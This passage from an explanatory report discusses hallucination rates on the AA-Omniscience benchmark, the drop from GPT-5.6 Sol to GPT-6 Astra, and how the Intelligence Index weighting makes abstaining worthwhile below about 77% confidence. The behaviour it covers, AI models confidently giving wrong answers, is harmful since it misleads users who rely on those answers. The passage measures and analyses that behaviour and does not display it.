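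The change on the previous version of the test is clearer. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this did not reduce accuracy. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have given fewer wrong answers overall. The result does not show which part of its training was responsible.

Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of the index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. This gives developers a reason to train models to abstain. With these weights, a model that is right on 60% of questions and has a hallucination rate of 50% can expect to raise its index score by answering one more question only if its chance of being right is above about 77%. If only accuracy counted, any chance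 above zero would be enough.
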